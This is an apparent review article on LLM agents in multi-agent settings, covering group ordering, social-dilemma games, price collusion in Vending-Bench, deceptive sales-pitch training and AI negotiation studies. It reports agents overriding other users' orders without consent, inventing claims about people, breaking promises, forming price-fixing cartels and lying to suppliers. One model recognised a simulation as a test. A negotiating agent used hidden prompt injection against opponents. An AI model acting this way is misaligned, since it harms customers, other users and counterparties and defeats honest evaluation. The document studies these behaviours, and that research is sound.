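Explicit instructions worked very well. The most effective set required agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to book an appointment before messaging anyone or ending the call. These instructions raised the success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, which shows that the agents were already able to do the job. Both rates are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator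 didn't get the same instructions.

### Messages that arrive after the order

In one group order, four colleagues share a $92 budget for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left a note asking the others not to buy expensive certified gluten-free dishes for him. He wants only two cheap gluten-free side dishes, so that everyone else can eat properly. An order that follows his request costs $91.90. Only Darius's agent can read the note, so it has to tell the other agents about the request.

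Across all the scenarios and four models, the special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 per cent of completed team orders, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. The software delivers a message only when the recipient finishes its current turn, so an agent could place the order while the message was still waiting. Orders met the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when the agent had received it, and 19 to 36 per cent of the time when it had not.

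Teams lost many requests to bad timing, partly because of how this particular software delivers messages. But agents also often failed to honour requests they had received.

Agents also changed other people's orders. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one edit went against the special request, for example by removing a dish the user wanted or adding one the user had declined. One Sonnet 5 run contained 519 such edits. An agent that orders Darius a full gluten-free meal may be trying to help, but it leaves less money for the others.

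In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent also invented a claim about a person, such as a preference it had no evidence for. Opus 5, one of the two models whose runs were examined, identified these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against human ones. They caution that the overrides and invented claims may not have caused the low scores.

To test remedies, the researchers reran team orders that had failed. A remedy has to beat the success rate of unchanged reruns, which was 45.5 per cent for Opus 5 and 30.3 per cent for Sonnet 5 because chance plays a large part in these runs.

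| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and approval from each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

A lead agent helped with the computing budget because it set priorities. Here, the lead only controlled who pressed the button, and it was as capable as any other agent of pressing too early. Making the agent read its messages before pressing the button worked much better.

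House rules were much less effective than the coordinator. In new runs, the agents' prompts told them to wait until everyone had something in the order and not to change another user's items without permission from that user's agent. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 58 per cent of the time, up from 44 per cent, and Sonnet 5 teams 61 per cent, up from 37. More than 90 per cent of the harmful edits to another user's items still came before any message from that user's agent. The agents broke a rule stated in their prompts, which is a reason to build important rules into the platform where possible.

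### Serving one user or the whole group

A group can score well overall even when one of its members gets a bad result. In the budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because it freed tokens for more valuable work.

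Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* covers the other side of this trade-off. It measures how much value agents obtain for a user, and how carefully they act, when they schedule meetings or buy products on the user's behalf. Tough negotiating could raise an agent's score on this benchmark but make it perform worse when it shares a budget with other agents.

A coordinator avoids many of the failures, but everyone has to trust it with their information. In the dinner example, the coordinator can read all four colleagues' notes, including Darius's medical ones. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* studies this arrangement, in which one agent handles several users' private information and conflicting objectives. People from different companies may be unwilling to share an agent, and agents that meet by chance on a shared system have no coordinator.

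Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. Some OpenAI agents have already risked failing their own tasks to gain information for their group, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

*AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (i24NEWS, 2026) describes a METR case in which an agent at first doubted whether it should give up its remaining running time. Other agents kept encouraging it until it agreed to an experiment that would end its run. Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, suggests that training may have made the models too agreeable, that they may have picked up self-sacrifice from human writing, or that developers may have rewarded them for a group's success. None of these explanations has been tested. If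 agreeableness is the cause, the agent sacrificed its user's task because it gave in to pressure, much as agents do when they give up right answers in a discussion.

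## Messages between players in social dilemmas

Small games with fixed payoffs let researchers isolate the effect of a message, which is hard to do on a shared server or calendar, where many things can go wrong at once. Researchers mostly use social dilemmas, in which a group does well if its members cooperate but each member has some reason not to. Communication is one of the strongest aids to cooperation among people in such games, according to research cited in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026). Among LLM agents, its effect depends on the game and on who is talking.

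### Three games

In a stag hunt, each player hunts either stag or hare. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) uses a version with four players, who catch the stag only if all of them hunt it. The table shows one player's points.

| | All three others hunt stag | At least one other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 10 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

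Hunting stag is the better choice if the chance that all three others join in is above 30 per cent. If they decide independently, each must be at least 67 per cent likely to hunt stag, since 0.67³ is about 0.3. A message can help the players settle on a plan. A player who intends to hunt hare has no reason to lie about it, because it gets 3 points whatever the others do.

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who each cooperate or defect.

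| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting always earns a player more than cooperating, yet two defectors get 1 point each and two cooperators get 3. Both players want their partner to cooperate, even if they plan to defect themselves, so a promise in a single-round game is cheap talk that the partner has little reason to believe. In a repeated game, a player can signal what it intends to do next, and the partner can then see whether it does so.

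In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a common pot. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version, four players have 20 tokens each. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four.

| | Others contribute everything | Others contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute 20** | 32 | 8 |
| **Contribute nothing** | 44 | 20 |

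In a social dilemma, a player can use messages to gain the others' trust and then abuse it. If all four players promise to contribute everything but one contributes nothing, that player gets 44 tokens and the others get 24 each instead of 32.

### One word in the stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt was a pilot for a study of whether agents could learn to cooperate by playing a series of other games. Mixed groups of four models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek) played three rounds. Without messages, they never cooperated. When each agent could first send the group a single word, they cooperated 96.7 per cent of the time. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, cooperation rose from 52.2 per cent without messages to 100 per cent with them.

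The agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73 per cent of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they don't name an action.

The change in the prompt may have contributed to this jump. Agents that could send a word also read that their message should "help you coordinate with others", an instruction the silent agents did not receive. Madmoun and Lahlou report the same pattern for the stronger models GPT-4o and o1-preview, but they tested those in a public goods game that multiplied the pot by four. With four players, contributors lose no tokens by cooperating because they get back everything they put in.

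*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) repeated the four-player game over five rounds. When no agent was programmed to lie, all four hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds. One agent was then replaced with a script that always sent "stag" and always hunted hare. This made a successful stag hunt impossible, and the share of the other agents hunting stag fell from 98 per cent in the first round to 43 per cent in the second. The Qwen and Llama agents mostly kept hunting stag and earned an average of 0.45 points per round, while Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped and earned 2.42.

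One liar can do this much damage because the hunt fails unless every player takes part. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, in a hunt that needed only three of five players. When the software reversed one agent's choice and reported the reversed choice to the others, the group still succeeded 97 per cent of the time. With four agents' choices reversed, success fell to 12 per cent. Most of that fall came directly from the reversals, since the agents' original choices would have succeeded 78 per cent of the time.

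El Mir and colleagues also hid some of the messages. When agents were told they could see only their two neighbours' messages, the whole group hunted stag in 5 per cent of rounds. When the software hid the same messages without telling them, the whole group hunted stag in every round. The researchers conclude that agents become suspicious when they reason about players they can't see. However, the informed agents' prompt also asked them to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, which may have caused some of the suspicion.

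### Recovering from a defection

Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can break down even when no player lies, because one may defect by mistake. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube built such mistakes into their experiment in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026). Two agents running on Google's Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds with the payoffs in the table above. After each agent chose, the software had a 10 per cent chance of flipping its action. The partner saw only the result, so it couldn't tell a mistake from a deliberate defection. Two agents that always meant to cooperate would both do so in only 81 per cent of rounds on average (0.9 × 0.9).

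The agents' prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round after each one, which makes cooperation worthwhile with the right partner. Suppose the partner cooperates until the agent first defects, then always defects. Ignoring mistakes, an agent that always cooperates can expect 3 / 0.3 = 10 points in total. One that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and can expect another 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 after that, for a total of 7.3.

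Each agent had one of three personas, which its partner couldn't see. Neutral agents received no special instructions. Benevolent agents were told to care about their partner's payoff as much as their own and to avoid deceiving their partner, but to defend their own score against exploitation. Deceptive agents were told to put their own payoff first and that they could consider misleading their partner. In the open condition, an agent could send one sentence after making its choice, and its partner read it before choosing again. In the silent condition, the agents couldn't communicate. Every pairing of personas played 15 games in each condition.

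In one silent game, two neutral agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". After that, one would return to cooperation just as the other retaliated, and by round 20 they had stopped cooperating for good. In an open game, a similar pair both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

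Across all games, the chance that a neutral agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9 per cent without messages to 22 per cent with them. If those chances stayed constant, an agent would take about 11 rounds on average to cooperate again without messages, and 4 or 5 rounds with them.

The messages could help because most were honest. Those from benevolent and neutral agents carried 0.50 and 0.49 bits of information about the sender's next action, where one bit would settle a 50–50 choice. Messages from deceptive agents carried only 0.02 bits, because these agents mostly promised to cooperate whether or not they went on to do so. They broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1 per cent and benevolent agents broke none.

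Lying earned deceptive agents few points because their partners stopped cooperating. They averaged 1.63 points per round against benevolent partners, which earned 1.68, while two neutral agents earned 2.33 each. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used these payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful personas spread. Deceptive agents died out when players could exchange messages, but without messages they could take over and hold a population in 26 per cent of the simulations.

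The benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 28 per cent of rounds without messages and 33 per cent with them, although these averages include games against deceivers.

### A liar that nobody can exclude

Tirapongprasert and colleagues set their public goods game in a shared orchard. In each round, four agents choose between harvesting apples and cleaning up waste. The harvesters split the apples equally, and the cleaners get none. Waste grows by 8 units per round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners can hold it steady. The apple supply shrinks once waste exceeds 15 units, and falls to zero when waste reaches 100 units.

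The table shows average payoffs per round in groups where one agent had a different persona from the other three.

| Group | Lone agent, silent | Lone agent, open | Each of the others, silent | Each of the others, open | Group total, silent | Group total, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 | 10.18 | 11.27 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 | 10.01 | 11.50 |
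| One benevolent, three neutral | 2.03 | 2.17 | 2.45 | 2.07 | 9.38 | 8.38 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 | 9.19 | 8.67 |

Messages almost doubled the deceiver's payoff among benevolent agents, from 3.76 to 7.13. The deceiver claimed to be cleaning in 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested. The other agents cleaned more often when they could talk, which raised the total harvest, but the deceiver's gain was larger than the total increase, and each of the others ended up with less.

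Groups without a deceiver produced less in total when they could talk. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute this to too much cleaning, which left apples unpicked. But messages made the split of earnings fairer when a neutral agent joined three benevolent ones. Without messages, the neutral agent earned more than twice as much as each of the others, and with messages it earned less than they did.

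In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can refuse to cooperate with a particular partner. Defecting against a partner that keeps defecting cuts the partner's payoff from 5 points to 1, raises the agent's own from 0 to 1, and affects nobody else. In the orchard, an honest agent can reduce the deceiver's share for a round by also harvesting instead of cleaning, but the waste then builds up for everyone. If all four agents stopped cleaning when the waste was at 15 units, it would reach 95 units after ten rounds and the apple supply would fall to about 6 per cent of its maximum. The honest agents had evidence of the lies because they could see what everyone had done in earlier rounds, but they could not exclude the liar.

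Players who can punish one another can target a free-rider, but punishment can reduce payoffs. In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's experiments, players in a ten-round public goods game could spend one token to take three from another player. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens. If nobody had contributed or punished, each player would have kept 200. Agents that had signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

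A group can sometimes get a free-rider to cooperate without punishment. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents played a public goods game with tokens. Groups of Qwen agents contributed nothing when they couldn't send messages. But when one Qwen agent joined four Claude agents and all of them could send messages, the group cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time. Any contribution above zero counted as cooperation, so this figure doesn't show how generous the agents were.

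In groups of identical models, cooperation averaged 59 per cent without messages, 70 per cent with private messages and 92 per cent with public ones. Gemini groups, however, cooperated less with private messages (31.5 per cent) than with none (55.5 per cent). Seyedin and colleagues suggest that private messages lead to side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, while public ones set a norm for the whole group.

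Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested only one model, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and set its personas by prompt. The deceptive prompt invites the agent to mislead, so the 84 per cent rate of broken promises reflects how Gemma responds to that prompt, not how often agents would lie without one.

### Promises by stronger models

Larger models also depart from announced actions without being told to deceive. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six single-round games. The models departed from the action announced for them in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The researchers had written the announcements, so the models weren't breaking promises they had made themselves.

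In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, an agent made a private plan, announced an action and then acted. The researchers told agents to maximise their own outcome and didn't require them to keep their word.

The rate of broken promises varied with the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a promise in the game where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member. This game resembles a stag hunt because everyone gains by matching the others. Claude broke 61.9 per cent of its promises in a game where one player had to bear a cost for everyone. In the public goods game, Claude and GPT-5.2 both broke nearly all their promises in the first round but no more than about one in ten by the end, while Llama 4 Maverick broke more than 80 per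 cent throughout.

Agents sometimes became more honest without becoming more cooperative. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal that the others will help pay for. When Claude and GPT agents played together, they at first said they would order cheap meals, then ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they truthfully said they would order expensive meals. Their trust in one another rose, but their payoffs stayed the same.

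Llama agents playing among themselves did the opposite, announcing expensive meals but ordering cheap ones. They earned 2.99 points each per round, close to the 3 points for full cooperation. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned only 0.02, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. The Llama agent appeared to treat the others' announcements as true, ordering cheap meals when the Claude agents said they would do so. This mismatch between the models did little harm in games where trusting another player doesn't transfer money to them.

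### Copies that act in step

Copies of one Claude model tended to make the same choices in Anthropic's software swarms and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Although the agents in the game could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their payoffs. Anthropic gives no figures and no comparison with agents that could not communicate, so the effect of the messages is unclear.

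Acting alike isn't a problem in itself, because two agents certain to make the same choice would do best to cooperate and get 3 points each instead of the 1 they would get by defecting. But when every copy defects at once, there is no cooperator to exploit.

Messages have also increased cooperation among smaller models. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports on 19,200 repeated games played by four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without messages, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time. Many pairs of Qwen agents switched together in every round, even in a game where one action was always better. When agents could send one sentence before acting, they switched 18.9 per cent of the time, and mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Qwen and Granite accounted for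 most of the drop in switching, while the other two models switched only slightly less.

### People and agents sharing a resource

According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups of LLM agents in GovSim, a 2024 test, used up the renewable resource they shared. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of GPT-4 agents with groups of humans as they harvested apples from six trees. Apples grew back depending on how many were left, and a tree died if someone picked its last apple. A greedy bot harvested throughout, and the software occasionally removed apples at random.

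Each group's score measured how well it maintained the apples, the trees and a fair distribution through these disruptions. Human groups scored consistently higher than LLM groups, with or without messages. Messages helped people only modestly, since people already did well in silence, but helped the LLM agents much more. Even with messages, the LLM groups tended to exhaust the apples by the end.

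People and agents harvested at similar rates, but people seem to have spared the last apple on each tree. An agent can do this without a promise from anyone, but it works only if the others leave that apple alone too. Messages could have helped players coordinate this, but both groups mainly used them to share observations and rarely proposed or made agreements.

GPT-4 is also an old model by now. The comparison wasn't quite even, because people saw the orchard on a screen and talked aloud, while the agents worked from written descriptions of what was near them. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well the agents understood their surroundings.

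## Rival sellers and bargaining agents

When rival sellers collude, their cooperation harms their customers. Competition can serve customers, although sellers can also compete by misleading them.

### Undercutting and price floors

In the standard model of price competition, named after Joseph Bertrand, sellers of the same product each set a price, and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 wholesale per item and set their prices in whole dollars. In each round, 100 customers buy one item each, and if the prices are equal, the sellers split the customers evenly.

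If both sellers charge $15, each sells 50 items at a profit of $5 and earns $250. If one cuts its price to $14, it gets all 100 customers and earns $400. Its rival then cuts to $13, and so on until both charge $11 and earn $50 each. Neither gains by cutting further, because selling to all 100 customers at $10 would earn nothing.

The sellers can avoid this by agreeing on a price floor of $15. Their combined profit then rises from $100 to $500 per round, and the extra $400 comes entirely from customers, who pay $1,500 instead of $1,100 for the same items.

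As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a seller earns the most in a single round by undercutting, but then loses its rival's cooperation. If any undercutting lowers the price to $11 from the next round on, a seller that undercuts immediately earns $400 + $50 = $450 over two rounds, while two sellers that both keep to the floor earn $500 each.

More sellers make the floor harder to maintain. With eight sellers, each earns only $62.50 per round at the floor but could still earn $400 by undercutting the other seven. Keeping to the floor then earns more only if the floor lasts for more than seven rounds.

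### High prices without an agreement

LLM agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices over many rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales, and was prompted to maximise long-term profit. The prompt didn't mention collusion or price wars, or that the rival was a computer program. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, which is what the sellers would charge if they competed only once.

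Older pricing algorithms had also learned to do this, but they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them. An LLM agent needs only a prompt, and small changes in the prompt's wording had a large effect on profits. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopolist. A company could therefore raise prices for its customers by adding a harmless-looking sentence to the prompt.

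The agents' written reasoning often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars. The resulting prices were substantially higher. The agents also tended to respond to a low price by setting low prices for several rounds, which makes undercutting less attractive. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the results hold for GPT-5.2.

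Agents can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of each of several products to sell and divided up the market.

### Sellers with a private channel

In an August 2026 experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents acted as sellers in a Bertrand game. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel to talk in, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

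In the first round, one agent pointed out that everyone's wholesale price was 10 and warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". It also offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". Such messages are cheap talk, but the other sellers can see prices afterwards and check whether a seller kept its word.

When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, since fully competitive sellers also end up charging the same price ($11 in the example above). The gap between price and cost would be better evidence, but Anthropic gives no figures for it. The evidence from the private channel is stronger because the agents wrote down what they were agreeing to.

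The difference also matters in law. In the United States, an explicit agreement to fix prices is illegal, but sellers that only follow each other's public prices usually break no law. A regulator could find the price floors by reading the agents' messages, but would find no agreement where agents only matched prices. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

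### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Anthropic links the collusion to agents' tendency to act alike, which leaves open whether different models would collude too. Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, puts different models in competition. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine at a shared location for a simulated year. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. In a July 2026 round, the agents knew that their rivals were AI agents but not which models.

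Several models have colluded. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, describes a round in which Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate that competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

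In the July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cartel and then undercut it. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, says that all three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol suggested that none of them sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

The cut cost Sol one cent per bottle. If all customers bought from the cheapest machine, Sol would earn 64 cents from each, compared with an average of 22 cents per customer if the sellers shared them equally at the agreed price. Buyers gained almost nothing from the betrayal, since they still paid 64 cents above the wholesale price. Sol ended the year with about $7,400, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and well ahead of Kimi K3 with $3,200.

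Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three newer models colluded in four games played in September. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with $10,530 on average, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

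All three still lied to their suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but been refused. The competing supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

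Both examples come from solo runs with no rival seller, so rivalry can't explain them. The goal of making as much money as possible may have been enough to cause them. But lying wasn't necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest solo average, $15,515.

Good behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real markets. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the solo version as a test and remembered details from the paper about the test. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a set-up. A model that refuses to join a cartel because it thinks someone is testing it might join one elsewhere.

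### Training sellers to win customers

Customers can compare prices, but they often can't check a seller's claims about a product before buying it. In El and Zou's experiment, the sellers competed only on their product descriptions.

El and Zou had 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, choose between two competing sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. They then trained small Qwen and Llama models on the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou applied the same procedure to campaign statements about real candidates and to social media posts about news articles.

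One product was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the case's material. After text feedback training, the model's pitch described the case's "soft and flexible silicone material" as a selling point, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Similarly, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post.

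GPT-4o checked the texts for misrepresentation or disinformation. The table shows the results of text feedback training. The third column gives the share of comparisons in which the audience preferred the trained model to the untrained one, so 50 per cent would mean no gain.

| Task | Model | Trained model preferred | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
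| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, but most texts were not flagged. For Llama's sales pitches, the 14 per cent increase means three or four more flagged pitches out of 1,024.

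Except for social media, the paper's headline figures also pair gains from one model with harms from another. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales came from a Llama model trained without text feedback, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent, not the headline 14.0 per cent. For elections, the 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came from Llama, while the 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation and the 12.5 per cent rise in populism came from Qwen.

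The measurement is uncertain. GPT-4o checked each set of texts three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share of Llama's sales pitches before and after training, so the 14 per cent increase depends on the third. Qwen's social media result is much more reliable, with 1.6 to 1.8 per cent of posts flagged before training and 4.7 to 4.9 per cent after it.

To validate GPT-4o as a detector, people labelled 20 texts for each kind of harm. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of the 20 sales pitches, including all ten that the people considered honest. But ten honest pitches are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several per cent, which could be larger than the rate of deception El and Zou were trying to measure.

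El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated audiences described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 per cent on average and populism by 19 per cent, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average. Populism is also a poor measure of deception, since a populist statement can be true.

The gain in sales seems to extend to real customers. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). It is less clear that competition caused the deception. No version of the experiment trained models on randomly chosen pitches, so some of the extra errors might have come from the training process itself.

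### Warm and dominant negotiators

Rival sellers want the same customers, but a buyer and a seller usually need each other. If they negotiate only over price, every dollar one gains costs the other a dollar, yet both lose if they fail to agree. Negotiators call this distributive bargaining.

When two parties negotiate several issues at once, they can also make the deal more valuable for both, which is called integrative bargaining. For example, a long lease might be worth 30 points to a landlord and cost the tenant 10, while a lower rent is worth 30 points to the tenant and costs the landlord 10. If they trade one for the other, each gains 20 points. The trade creates 40 points of value in total, and each party claims 20.

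*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do better by being pleasant or by being tough. A competition run from MIT invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated against all the others over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

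Another model, GPT-4.5, rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). The two ratings are separate, so a prompt can score high on both. The table shows how the ratings related to the results in the tenancy and job negotiations.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | No significant difference |
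| Own points, including failed negotiations | More | No significant difference |
| Own points when there was a deal | Fewer | More |
| Value created when there was a deal | No significant difference | Less |

Warm agents did better overall because fewer of their negotiations failed. In a hypothetical example, an agent that reaches a deal 80 per cent of the time and earns 50 points per deal averages 40 points per negotiation. An agent that earns 60 points per deal but reaches one only 60 per cent of the time averages 36.

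Comparing only completed deals may exaggerate how much warmth worsens an agent's terms. A cold agent's difficult negotiations tend to fail and drop out of the comparison, while a warm agent closes some of them on modest terms. The contestants also chose their agents' styles, and those who asked for warmth may have written better prompts in other ways. A cleaner test would use one prompt and vary only the tone it asks for.

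Every agent in these negotiations faced the same payoffs, so payoffs can't explain why some did better. Tone seems to have affected whether the other side accepted a deal. The transcripts fit this explanation, since warm agents expressed gratitude more often and phrased more of their proposals as possibilities.

The agent that claimed the most value used a prompt called "Inject+Voss". It cheated by hiding commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions (a prompt injection attack). When an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" It ranked in the bottom 4 per cent on the other agents' ratings of their experience.

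The best all-round agent prepared before negotiating. It worked out its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted, and it took precautions against revealing them. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for its opponents' ratings, so an agent can get good terms and still be rated well by its opponents.

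### Agents trading for real people

GPT-4o-mini was a small model, and the goods in the MIT competition were imaginary. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold employees' actual belongings. Each of the 69 participants had a budget of $100 and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to trade and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then haggled on Slack without human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one deal, an agent bought its participant a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

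Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and items, though only one run led to real exchanges. In two of the runs, it randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

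The agents' tone mattered less. Some participants asked for a friendly agent and others for an aggressive one that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews. After adjusting for those asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on what sellers got. Aggressive instructions also didn't significantly affect how likely an item was to sell or how much buyers paid.

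Aggression may still make a difference. Buyers with aggressive agents paid an estimated 56 cents more, but the published statistics imply a margin of error of about $4 in either direction, so the experiment could have failed to detect a saving as large as the one Opus buyers got. Participants also chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the comparison between models is much more reliable.

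One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". In character, it wiped away a tear over a folding bike listed at about $75, then pointed out the bike's faults and offered $55. It and the seller's agent, both running on Opus, settled on $65. An agent can be sentimental or charming and still bargain hard, so the other side can learn little from its manner about what it will accept.

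In one of the mixed runs, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.
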